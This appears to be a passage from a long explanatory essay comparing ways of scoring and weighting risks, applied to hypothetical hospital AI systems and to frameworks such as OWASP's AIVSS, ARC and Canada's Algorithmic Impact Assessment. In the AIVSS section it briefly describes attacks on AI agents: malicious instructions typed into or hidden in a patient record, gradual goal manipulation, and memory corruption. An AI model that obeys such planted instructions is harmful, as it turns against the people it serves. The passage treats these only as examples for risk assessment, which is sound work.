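| The assistant often freezes for a few seconds | 4 | 0.5 + 2 | 0.5 + 2 | 25 |

The freezing assistant scores two and a half times as high as D, a disaster with a million victims. Rating D as latent instead of easily detectable would raise its score only to 16, the maximum for any hazard with a very low frequency. D's score would be the same if it harmed ten people or everyone alive.

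B's score depends heavily on interpretation. An assessor who takes frequency to mean the chance of harm per patient, 1 in 500, might rate it low, which scores 2. If a pharmacist takes an hour to prepare the drug, the onset is arguably rapid instead of instantaneous. Since all the errors occur in one hospital, someone could call them localized instead of random. With all three changes, the score is 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9, which puts B below D.

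Simkin and colleagues write that the exact size of each score offers little insight because people perceive risks differently. They say the comparison across hazards and models is what matters, but here that comparison changes.

Human oversight also has little effect on the score, because the framework treats it as a way of slowing a hazard's onset. If a clinician's approval moves the onset from instantaneous to rapid, B's score falls by only a quarter, from 48 to 36, even though the clinician stops nine out of ten harmful orders. An assessor could also lower the frequency rating, but with 50,000 patients the harm in A is still almost certain to occur this year, so the rating stays high if frequency is measured per year.

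NVIDIA would probably not overlook D. The assistant would go to the committee because its capabilities are undefined, and the framework names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as hazards for which frontier models need stress tests. It is less specific about which test results should cause concern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that nine of twelve companies' policies, but not NVIDIA's, define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. NVIDIA's committee would therefore have to judge D from the description of the hazard and the test results, and disregard its score of 10 out of 64.

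## Weighting attributes: value models and their conditions

An organisation that wants a disaster with a million victims to outrank a frozen screen has to decide how much each attribute counts. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard way of doing this in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). In their multi-attribute value theory, an assessor gives each attribute a score from 0 to 1, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

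$$V = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(x_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of an attribute, such as the number of victims, $v_i$ is the value function that converts this level into a score, and $w_i$ is the weight. Analysts usually assign a score of 1 to the best level, but for risks it is easier to assign 1 to the worst, so that a higher total means a more serious risk. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, considers value models perhaps the most intuitive multi-criteria methods, and the ones with the best-understood theory. The theory includes conditions for when the scores can legitimately be added, which the inventors of the risk priority number never supplied for their method.

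### One set of weights, two rankings

Suppose the developer compares the four invented risks on individual risk and on the size of the worst single event, weighted 60:40. D's million victims could be any of the 8 billion people alive, so each person's yearly risk is 1/100,000 × 1 million/8 billion, or 1 in 800 million. The scale for individual risk runs from that value up to B's 1 in 500, and the scale for the worst event runs from one victim to a million.

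On a linear scale the score is proportional to the risk. A patient in A faces a tenth of the risk of a patient in B, so A scores 0.10. On a logarithmic scale there are 6.2 tenfold steps between 1 in 800 million and 1 in 500, and A is 5.2 steps above the lower risk, so it scores 0.84. For the worst event, D scores 1 and the others score 0 on both scales.

| Risk | Individual risk, linear | Total | Individual risk, logarithmic | Total |
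|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

D is far above A on the linear scale and below it on the logarithmic one, with the same facts and the same weights.

On the repaired risk matrix, adding logarithms was a way to multiply. Here the two attributes are separate concerns, so the shape of the scale has to reflect how much people care about each change. A logarithmic scale gives the same value to cutting someone's risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5,000 as to cutting it from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 500 million, although the first change prevents 100,000 times as much harm. That is hard to defend, so the linear scale is the better choice for individual risk.

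This doesn't fix the model, though. If D became 10,000 times as likely, so that the disaster had a 1 in 10 chance each year, D's linear total would rise only from 0.40 to 0.404, because the worst event would be no larger and each person's risk would still be small compared with that of a patient in B. These two attributes barely reflect the probability of a disaster, and no choice of weights can fully correct for that.

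The totals also depend on the assumption about who is exposed. If D threatened only a particular million people, each would face a risk of 1 in 100,000. On the logarithmic scale, D would then total 0.62 and rank first. A would drop to 0.43 because C would now mark the bottom of the scale.

### When adding is legitimate

A weighted sum can reproduce someone's order of preference if their attributes satisfy mutual preferential independence, along with some technical conditions. As *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) explains, this means that the trade-offs among any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the rest. (With only two attributes there is no third to vary, and theorists need a stronger condition.)

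Autonomy and stakes fail this test once another attribute, such as delay, also matters. A hospital might accept an hour's delay to have a person approve each drug order, but an archive that uses AI to sort old letters wouldn't accept a minute. The trade-off between autonomy and delay therefore depends on the stakes. A weighted sum can't represent this, because approval always improves the score by one fixed amount and an hour's delay always worsens it by another. Any weights that favor waiting an hour for approval at the hospital also favor it at the archive.

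If stakes and autonomy were the only attributes, and they were multiplied together, the assessor could add their logarithms. This doesn't work once delay is included, because the loss it causes adds to the harm instead of multiplying it.

Preferential independence also guarantees only a ranking of the alternatives. A manager who wants to conclude that one improvement is worth twice as much as another needs further assumptions about strength of preference. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) finds that some papers justify an additive model by preferential independence without mentioning those assumptions.

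The condition for using an additive model is even stricter when outcomes are uncertain, and a pair of coin tosses can test it. In the first toss, heads gives you an unsupervised system that orders drugs, and tails gives you a supervised one that sorts letters. In the second, heads gives you a supervised system that orders drugs, and tails gives you an unsupervised one that sorts letters. Both tosses offer the same chance of autonomy and the same chance of high stakes, so anyone with additive preferences must be indifferent between them. Most people would surely choose the second. *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, a set of engineering lecture notes, still recommends the additive form as a first approximation for complex problems. That is reasonable when the interactions between attributes are weak, but the interaction between autonomy and stakes is not weak.

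### Letting attributes interact

Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative form adds a term for the combination. With two attributes it is

$$V = k_1 v_1 + k_2 v_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2)\, v_1 v_2$$

Let $v_1$ be autonomy and $v_2$ be stakes, and suppose the assessor chooses $k_1 = 0.01$ and $k_2 = 0.10$. The combination then has a coefficient of 0.89:

| | A person approves | Nobody approves |
|---|---|---|
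| Sorting old letters | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ordering drugs | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Removing the person adds 0.90 for drug orders but only 0.01 for letters. The increase for drug orders is tenfold, like the one between A and B. The first coin toss now averages 0.50 and the second 0.055, which fits the preference for the second.

With more attributes the formula becomes

$$1 + KV = \prod_i (1 + K k_i v_i)$$

where the assessor sets the $k_i$, and $K$ follows from the requirement that $V$ is 1 when every attribute is at its worst. A single constant governs all the interactions, so if autonomy and stakes make each other worse, every other pair must do so too. An assessor who believes that autonomy aggravates high stakes but partly makes up for slow staff needs a more general formula, with more numbers to estimate. The assessor also has to judge combinations, which is harder than judging one attribute at a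 time.

### What a weight measures

The weights in a value model don't measure importance in the everyday sense. Each measures what it is worth to move an attribute from its worst level to its best. Swing weighting asks about that directly:

1. Imagine a system that is at the worst level on every attribute.
2. Choose the attribute you would most like to move to its best level, and give that change 100 points.
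3. Give each of the other changes points in proportion.
4. Divide all the points by their total.

Weights of 60:40 correspond to 100 and 67 points. On the scales above, they mean that cutting individual risk from 1 in 500 to almost nothing is worth one and a half times as much as reducing the worst accident from a million victims to one. Few people would agree with that trade, even though a 60 per cent weight for individual risk sounds moderate. People would probably also ask how many face the 1 in 500 risk, which the attribute doesn't record.

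An attribute's weight has to change when its range does. If the hospital switches B off, the worst remaining individual risk is A's 1 in 5,000, so A's linear score rises from 0.10 to 1. If the weights stay at 60:40, A now totals 0.60 and overtakes D, although neither has changed. The swing in individual risk is only a tenth as large as before, so its weight should fall from 0.60 to 0.06, against 0.40 for the worst event. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.13 and 0.87, and D stays ahead of A.

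When an attribute's range changes, people usually adjust its weight less than the theory requires. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber varied the ranges and found an average adjustment of 0.34, on an index where 0 is no adjustment and 1 is the full adjustment. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), Fischer compared swing weights and trade-off questions with direct ratings of importance, and found that the direct ratings didn't respond to the range at all.

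Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and so see no reason to revise their weights when an experimenter changes the list of options. But von Nitzsch and Weber also tested weights based on such an intuitive range, and these were no better than the others. Even if people have a stable range in mind, their weights are wrong unless the model uses the same range. An AI assessor can avoid part of the problem by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for example at one victim and 8 billion, and asking about the swing between them.

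How an assessor divides up the attributes also affects the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives described with three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail got significantly more weight. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose that people start from equal weights and adjust too little, much as they do when they divide probability among categories. They also offer a way to correct for this bias.

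The evidence for this bias is stronger for groups than for individuals. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, point out that averages over many people tend towards equal weights and don't describe how any one person behaves. But organisations often average their experts' weights, so a bias in the average is still a problem for them.

Giving every AI risk on a list equal weight favours the domains that are divided into more risks, whether or not they matter more. The 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts belong to seven domains, with six in the socioeconomic and environmental domain and two in privacy and security. An organisation that weighted all 24 equally would give the first domain 25% of the total weight and the second 8%.

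### Comparing in pairs

Thomas Saaty's analytic hierarchy process obtains weights by asking about two criteria at a time. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026), which applies a version of it to judging language models, describes the procedure. The assessor fills in a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ whose entries state how many times as important one criterion is as another. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the solution of

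$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. With two criteria this is trivial: an answer of 1.5 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With three, the answers can conflict. Someone who rates privacy twice as important as cost, and cost three times as important as speed, ought to rate privacy six times as important as speed. If they answer four, the equation finds a compromise, and a consistency ratio shows how badly the answers clash.

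This is a useful check for careless answers, but perfectly consistent answers can still be meaningless, because the question "how many times as important" doesn't include a range. The fuzzy version lets an assessor record hesitation by entering "between one and two" instead of 1.5, but the question is still just as vague.

The usual procedure also compares the options in pairs and gives each a share of every criterion, and this causes a problem called rank reversal. Suppose an assessor rates A nine times as bad as D on individual risk, and D nine times as bad as A on the worst event. (Nine is the top of Saaty's scale.) A then has 0.9 of the first criterion and 0.1 of the second. With weights of 60:40 it totals 0.58, against 0.42 for D. Now a second hospital installs an identical copy of A:

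| | Individual risk | Worst event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/19 | 1/11 | 0.32 |
| Copy of A | 9/19 | 1/11 | 0.32 |
| D | 1/19 | 9/11 | 0.36 |

D moves to the top because A's large share of individual risk is now split between A and its copy. Belton and Gear discovered this kind of reversal in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies* (1983). According to *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2018), their proposal for a different normalisation began a long dispute with Saaty and Luis Vargas. They divided each score by the largest one instead of by the sum. Adding a copy then leaves the ranking unchanged, but adding an option with a more extreme score can still change it, as B does on the linear scale above.

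Saaty defends rank reversal by arguing that a new option sometimes ought to change the order of the existing ones. A collector may value a rare stamp less after a second one turns up. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty holds that the order of independent options must stay the same unless the new option introduces criteria or changes judgements. The paper also distinguishes comparing options with each other from rating them one at a time. Pérez (1995), in *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP*, similarly argues that reversal doesn't invalidate the method, but that users need to know where it is suitable.

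A patient in hospital A is in the same danger whether or not another hospital buys the same software. An organisation that wants to use the process for AI risks should therefore rate each system against fixed standards.

### Outranking and vetoes

All the methods so far are compensatory, meaning that a good score on one attribute can offset a bad score on another. The main alternative is outranking, which compares options in pairs without calculating a total. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) explains the rule used in the ELECTRE family of outranking methods. One option outranks another if the attributes on which it is at least as good carry enough of the weight, and if it is not worse on any single attribute by more than a veto threshold.

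Suppose the weights are again 60:40, and a system counts as at least as safe as another if it is at least as safe on attributes carrying 55% of the weight. D is safer than A on individual risk, which carries 60%, so without a veto D counts as at least as safe as A. Now suppose a veto rules this out for any system whose worst accident has over 1,000 times as many victims as the other's. D no longer counts as at least as safe as A, because its worst accident is a million times larger. A doesn't count as at least as safe as D either, since it is safer only on the worst event, which carries 40%. The two are therefore incomparable, and a person has to decide between them.

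That answer is less convenient than a number but arguably more honest. The method still ranks some pairs. A outranks B because it has lower individual risk and their worst events are equally bad. If the assessor also sets an indifference threshold that ignores differences in individual risk below 1 in a million, C outranks D because they count as equal on individual risk and C is better on the worst event.

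Other versions make the veto gradual. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) gives the formula for ELECTRE III. The concordance $c$ is the weighted support for a claim, and the discordance $d_j$ is the strength of attribute $j$'s opposition to it, from 0 to 1. The credibility of the claim is $c$, unless some attribute opposes it more strongly than that:

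$$\rho = c \prod_{j:\, d_j > c} \frac{1 - d_j}{1 - c}$$

With support of 0.6 and opposition of 0.8 on one attribute, credibility drops to 0.6 × 0.2/0.4 = 0.3, below the usual cut-offs of 0.5 to 1. It would drop to zero if opposition on that attribute were complete.

ELECTRE-Tri sorts each option into a category by comparing it with fixed profiles instead of with the other options, so adding an option can't change how the others are sorted. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) describes the thresholds this method needs. A regulator might set the profile for "acceptable" at an individual risk of 1 in 1,000 and a worst event of 100 victims. With that profile, systems A and C pass, B fails on individual risk, and a veto stops D.

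A veto prevents compensation only beyond its threshold. Below it, attributes holding a majority of the weight can still override a bad rating, and PROMETHEE, another outranking method, has no veto at all. Outranking also needs more judgements than a weighted sum. With five attributes, an assessor has to choose 21 numbers: a weight, an indifference threshold, a preference threshold and a veto threshold for each attribute, plus the overall cut-off. Pairwise results can also be circular, with system A outranking B, B outranking C, and C outranking A. These drawbacks may help explain why the 2026 review of wellbeing indices found mainly academic uses and no official composite indicator built on ELECTRE or PROMETHEE.

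### Five sites for nuclear waste

The search for a site for the United States' first underground store of highly radioactive waste shows what a careful value model can contribute. A 1982 law required the government to nominate at least five sites and then recommend three for detailed study. *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites* (Merkhofer and Keeney, 1987) put the cost of studying each one at up to $1 billion.

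The U.S. Department of Energy (1986) scored the five sites on 14 measures for the period before the store closed: eight for deaths among workers and the public, four for effects on the environment and local communities, and two for costs. It used a weighted sum and stated its trade-offs openly. One death among the public counted as much as $4 million in costs, and one worker's death as much as $1 million. The totals, in millions of dollars or their equivalent, were:

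| Site | Rock | Health and safety | Environment and communities | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Tuff | 83 | 71 | 8,900 | 9,054 |
| Richton Dome, Mississippi | Salt | 64 | 139 | 9,970 | 10,173 |
| Deaf Smith County, Texas | Salt | 74 | 119 | 10,620 | 10,813 |
| Davis Canyon, Utah | Salt | 80 | 220 | 11,640 | 11,940 |
| Hanford, Washington | Basalt | 120 | 23 | 14,350 | 14,492 |

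Costs differ by up to $5.45 billion and everything else by at most $158 million, so costs determine the order of the sites. The department explained that earlier screening had removed the sites that were bad for health or the environment, but had ignored cost. The order stayed the same even when deaths were valued 25 times as highly.

A separate model covered leaks over the 100,000 years after closure. All five sites did so well on it that the combined ranking matched the one in the table for almost any split of the weight between the two periods. The analysts warned that these weights "most emphatically cannot" serve as indicators of importance. For example, a 50:50 split implied accepting about four cancer deaths before closure to prevent one afterwards. Valuing cancer deaths in the two periods equally required a weight of about 21% on the later period.

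In May 1986 the energy secretary chose Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford, which the analysis had ranked first, third and last. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Recommendation by the Secretary of Energy of Candidate Sites for Site Characterization* (1986) argued that the cost estimates were preliminary and that its siting guidelines placed cost among the least important considerations. Without costs, Hanford ranked first, followed by Yucca Mountain and Deaf Smith. The guidelines also called for sites in different types of rock where practicable, to guard against a flaw common to one type.

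The argument for diversity of rock types is sound, because the model scored each site alone and diversity is a property of a set of sites. Diversity explains why Hanford, the only basalt site, was on the list, but not why the department chose Deaf Smith over Richton Dome, since both are salt sites. On the department's figures, Deaf Smith cost $650 million more and was slightly worse for health and safety, but had an overall non-cost advantage equivalent to only $10 million.

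The argument about cost is weaker. Calling cost "least important" doesn't set a dollar value on a death. The model of the period before closure would have selected the department's three sites only if all the non-cost impacts had counted about 72 times as much, which would value a death among the public at about $290 million. The department could instead have argued that cost should matter only when it chose the final site, after detailed study. It said something close to this, but then it needed another reason to prefer Deaf Smith.

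*WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986), a report in the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange, noted that the department had already favoured the same three sites in December 1984, before it adopted the new method. Nevada sued on the day of the announcement and Texas the next day. In *A Review of the High‐Level Nuclear Waste Repository Siting Analysis*, Gregory and Lichtenstein (1987) judged the analysis "well done" but questioned its probabilities, two of its scales and some of its trade-offs. They found the logic of the recommendation "weak and unconvincing".

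*Analysis of MUA Decision Methodology*, a later critique, objected to the dominance of construction costs and said that amendments to the law in 1987 had made the whole analysis moot. The model had not settled the decision, but because its weights and ranges were public, critics could work out what the department's choice implied.

### Weights in recent AI methods

Few assessments of AI explain their weights well. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents while they run, rates an agent on autonomy, adaptability (whether it changes its behaviour in response to feedback) and continuity (whether it keeps information between sessions). It weights the three equally on the grounds that each poses a distinct problem and needs its own kind of oversight. That is a reason to record them separately, but not to weight them equally, because distinct problems can differ in seriousness.

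The resulting index runs from 0 to 1 and has four tiers. If B acts entirely on its own but never adapts and remembers nothing between patients, its scores of 1, 0 and 0 average 0.33, which is in the second-lowest tier. Adding a memory of past sessions would raise the average to 0.67 and move B up a tier, even if the memory made its orders safer. The index also has no attribute for stakes, so an agent that sorts letters with the same autonomy, adaptation and memory as B also gets 0.33.

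*Recursive Governance* (2026) does include stakes, as an impact rating from 1 to 10, alongside an autonomy rating from 1 to 5 and a score for the agent's tools. But its benchmarks for impact already depend on autonomy. An agent whose recommendations go to a human decision-maker gets a 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets a 10. By analogy, A would get 5 for impact and 1 for autonomy, and B would get 10 and 5. The clinician's approval therefore lowers both ratings, although an overdose is just as lethal in A as in B. An assessor who then chose separate weights for impact and autonomy would not know how much weight the approval had in total.

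## Composite scores built for AI agents and public services

An organisation without the time to elicit weights can use a ready-made instrument with a set rule for combining ratings. These rules vary widely. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, raises a security flaw's score according to what the AI agent containing it can do. ARC, the framework by Liu and colleagues, relies on an agent's worst rating. The Canadian government adds up the answers to a long questionnaire.

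### Raising a flaw's score for agents

Security teams commonly rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The assessor answers questions about how an attacker could reach the flaw, whether the attack needs an account or a user's help, and how badly it would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and services. In version 4.0, the assessor rates that damage twice, once for the vulnerable system and once for the systems connected to it. The calculator places the answers in a group whose score experts have set by judgement, then lowers that score slightly if the flaw is less severe than the group's worst case. The result is a base score from 0 to 10.

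OWASP argues that the same flaw is worse in an AI agent. Its example is a flaw with a base score of 8.0 that lets an attacker send commands to a database. OWASP considers this dangerous in a tool that only produces reports, but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor. Its scoring system, AIVSS, therefore starts from the base score and raises it according to ten properties of the agent, each rated 0, 0.5 or 1. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) announced the current version in March 2026.

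| Factor | What a rating of 1 means |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts in production or critical systems without approval |
| Tools | It has broad and powerful tools, such as control of cloud servers |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive its plans and actions |
| Context | It decides from broad signals about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies a lot and the guardrails are weak |
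| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | It can take on different roles or permissions while running |
| Multi-agent | It works in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | It can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

With $B$ for the base score and $F$ for the sum of the ten ratings, the formula is

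$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[B + (10 - B) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

The threat multiplier $T$ is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor $M$ is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Scores of at least 9.0 are critical, at least 7.0 high, at least 4.0 medium, and below 4.0 low.

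In one of OWASP's worked examples, an attacker types malicious instructions into an agent on the internet, and the agent uses its coding tools to infect the company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4 and the ratings add up to 9. With the default values of 0.97 and 1, the result is 9.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97 × 1 = 9.92, which rounds to 9.9.

Both defaults are deliberately pessimistic. OWASP treats a demonstrated attack as almost equivalent to a real one because an attack on an agent may be just a sentence of plain English, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working exploit. It assumes weak mitigation unless the assessor can show otherwise, because safeguards for agents are often incomplete or easy to bypass.

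### Crowding at the top

An earlier version, published by OWASP in 2025, took the plain average of the base score and the agent's total, then multiplied it by the threat value. OWASP reasoned that the flaw and the agent matter equally and that an average is easy to understand. But averaging can make a severe flaw look mild. With a base score of 9.4 and an agent total of 2, the formula gives 5.5.

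The new formula can't do this, because without mitigation the result never drops below the base score. The disadvantage is that it pushes the scores of capable agents together. These are the results for an agent total of 9:

| Base score | Average, version 0.5 | Version 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| 9.4 | 8.9 | 9.9 |

A minor flaw and a serious one whose CVSS scores differ by six points have composite scores less than one point apart, and both are rated critical. In the ten worked examples for version 0.8, the base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, but seven of the results are rated critical and three high.

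OWASP's formula uses an agent's capabilities to fill part of the gap between a flaw's base score and 10, so they add most where the flaw is mildest. Full autonomy adds 0.78 points at a base of 2.0 but only 0.06 at a base of 9.4. If the company in the example required a person to approve every action, the score would still round to 9.9. For the hospital, by contrast, removing the human matters most where unsupervised errors are worst. OWASP calls the capabilities a "force multiplier", but a flaw with a base of zero would score 8.7 in an agent whose capabilities total 9, whereas multiplying the base score would leave it at zero.

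This affects the advice that comes with the scores. In one worked example, an attacker gradually shifts an assistant's goals so that it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1 and the final score is 7.1. When the increase is that large, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of patching the flaw, because patching would barely lower the score. The formula would still give 6.3 if the base score fell to zero, but a complete patch would stop this particular attack, so it might reduce the danger much more than it reduces the score.

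Mitigation lowers the scores but leaves them clustered. Strong mitigation multiplies a score by 0.67, which cuts 9.9 to 6.6, from critical to medium. The highest possible score after strong mitigation is 6.7, so no strongly mitigated flaw can be rated high or critical. For an agent with a total of 6.5, the lowest in the worked examples, strongly mitigated scores range from 4.2 to 6.7 at the default threat value, so every such flaw is medium, whatever its base score. OWASP set the lower limit of 0.67 because it believes no safeguard can fully anticipate an agent's behaviour, and it describes the number as provisional until organisations report how well their mitigations work.

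### Where to enter the clinician

Suppose an attacker can hide an instruction in a patient's record that makes the model write a dangerous order. The flaw has a base score of 7.0 in both A and B, and the nine factors other than autonomy add up to 5. A, which has an autonomy rating of 0, scores 8.5, and B, which is fully autonomous, scores 8.7.

If clinicians catch 90% of these orders, as they do with the model's ordinary errors, they prevent 90% of the injuries but lower the score by only 0.2. The hospital could also enter the clinicians as a mitigation. A's score would then be 7.0 if the assessor considers them a partial mitigation, or 5.7 if the hospital has tested them and the assessor considers them a strong one. The same clinicians can therefore lower the score by between 0.2 and 3 points, depending on where the hospital enters them on the form.

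Tool access can also count twice. OWASP tells assessors to consider everything the agent can reach through its tools when they judge the damage to connected systems, which affects the base score. Assessors then rate the tools again among the ten factors.

The formula has no term for the number of people affected. In one worked example, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts down a city's water supply. This scores 9.2. In another, which scores 9.3, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money from a single chief executive. CVSS has an optional safety metric for physical injury, and OWASP recommended in 2025 that assessors report it alongside the score, but it doesn't change the score.

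### A warning about the decimals

OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal and that assessors should never average them across flaws. It also says assessors should treat all scores in one band as equivalent, so flaws scored 9.4 and 9.7 should get the same priority.

The advice to read only the bands is sound, but by that stage the formula has already added ten ordinal ratings and combined them with a base score that rests on expert judgement. Reading only the bands also discards most of the remaining information, since seven of the ten examples then tie for first place. A small change in one rating can also move an example into a different band. An example in which an insider corrupts an agent's memory scores 8.9, which is high, but it would have scored 9.1, which is critical, if the assessor had rated the agent's tools 1 instead of 0.5.

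In December 2025 the project asked its contributors to rank the ten kinds of risk. They put manipulation of an agent's goals among the top three, but the worked example for it has the lowest score of the ten. They ranked cascading failures, where one agent's error spreads to others, near the bottom, but the example for that risk has a critical score of 9.4. The rankings and scores needn't agree, because each score is for one scenario and the ranking covers whole categories. Still, the survey provides little support for the formula, though OWASP describes it as an external validation signal.

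### Twelve ratings, any of which is enough

ARC avoids arithmetic with ranks almost entirely. Liu and colleagues rate an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve attributes:

- **How it acts:** autonomy, scope of its decisions, authority to act, control over other agents, and whether its actions feed into later ones.
- **What it can reach:** number of systems, sensitivity of the data, routes by which data can leave, and risk from combining pieces of data.
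- **What lasts or spreads:** memory, reversibility, and "blast radius", meaning how widely harm could spread.

An agent is high risk if it scores 3 on any attribute or has the highest of the five autonomy levels. An agent that scores 1 throughout is low risk, and nearly all the rest are medium risk.

The stated rules also require an agent to average below 1.5 to be low risk. Liu and colleagues say this helps separate the two lower tiers, but it never affects the result. Any score of 2 or 3 already rules out the low tier, and an agent with only 1s always averages exactly 1.

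They chose the strict rule so that no number of low-risk properties could offset a single high-risk one. One of their examples is a decision support system that averages only 1.42 but handles regulated data, such as medical or financial records. An average would hide this, so the rule classifies the system as high risk.

The cost is saturation. If each rating were equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding a 3 on all twelve attributes would be

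$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{12} \approx 0.8\%$$

so more than 99% of agents would be in the top tier. About one in 531,000 would get 1s throughout. Real ratings aren't like this, because 3s are probably less common and tend to occur together. But even if only one agent in ten got a 3 on any given attribute, 72% would still be high risk if the ratings were independent. To keep the top tier to a fifth of agents under that assumption, a 3 on each attribute would have to be rarer than one in fifty.

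Each extra attribute makes this worse, because it can move the agent into the top tier but can't move it out. If ratings were evenly spread, NVIDIA's first stage would put only 36% of products in its top class, because only two of its attributes can reach the top rating.

The seven illustrative profiles in ARC give a more realistic picture:

| Type of agent | Sum of ratings | Number of 3s | Tier |
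|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 28 | 4 | High |
| Tool-using agent | 25 | 2 | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 23 | 4 | High |
| Decision support system | 17 | 1 | High |
| Transaction agent | 15 | 0 | Medium |
| Knowledge assistant | 14 | 0 | Medium |
| Code autocomplete | 14 | 0 | Medium |

Four of the seven profiles are high risk and none is low risk. Of the 84 ratings, 11 are 3s, and they fall in fewer profiles than expected by chance. Scattering them at random would make between five and six profiles high risk on average.

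Two of the medium results look wrong by the framework's own definitions. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as executing purchases and payments, and the rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3. But the agent's profile has a 1 for authority, which means "read-only or advisory". A 3 would put it in the top tier. The code autocomplete tool should be low risk according to the framework's separate guide to coding assistants, but it is rated medium because it remembers the session and sees internal code. Few useful agents would qualify as low risk if a tool that only suggests lines for a programmer to accept does not.

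Under ARC, all the hospital's systems would be high risk. A and B both handle patient records, which are regulated data. A tool that only sorts old letters would also handle regulated data if any of the letters mentioned a patient's illness. The assistant in C and D gets a 3 for blast radius because it is open to the public. ARC would therefore put the letter sorter in the same tier as a system that could cause a million casualties.

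Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that the rule is too strict. They mention ambient voice technology in Britain's National Health Service, which has high-risk features but has made clinical work much more efficient. They answer that flagging such features early lets developers build guardrails, and that products which ignore governance won't survive once the rules become binding. This would be reasonable if "high" meant only that someone should look at the flagged attribute, but the top tier also requires third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may require board approval. If a board has to approve nearly every agent, it could easily start doing so without much scrutiny, like the clinician who approves nearly every order.

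### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* before they automate an administrative decision, such as one about a benefit or a permit. As of May 2026, the tool has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Each answer about risk earns points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines one of four levels: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III and above that is Level IV. The level determines what the department has to do, including what kind of peer review it needs and how far a human must take part in the decisions.

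The Secretariat developed the questions with public institutions, academics and civil society groups, and it weights each one by how much risk it introduces. It has also changed them over time. The team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had a maximum of 126 points, compared with 169 now:

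| Area | Earlier maximum | Current maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 27 | 22 |
| System | 0 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 6 | 15 |
| Decision | 7 | 8 |
| Impact | 42 | 52 |
| Data | 44 | 55 |
| Total | 126 | 169 |

Adding up answers to such a broad set of questions can obscure the ones that matter most. The impact questions cover rights, health, dignity, income, reversibility and how long the effects last, but they account for only 31% of the points. A system that scored the maximum on all of them and zero elsewhere would be Level II, "moderate impact", while a system with no impact points could reach 69% and be Level III, "high impact", because of its data, its algorithm and the way the department runs the project.

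No real system would have answers that extreme. But suppose a system makes a grave decision and gets 45 of the 52 points for impact and all 8 for the decision. If its data and code are in good order and it gets only 20 of the other 109 points, its total is 73 out of 169, or 43%, which is still "moderate". The total is a better guide to how much legal and procedural care a project needs than to how badly the system could hurt someone. Guiding that care is part of what the Secretariat wants the total to do.

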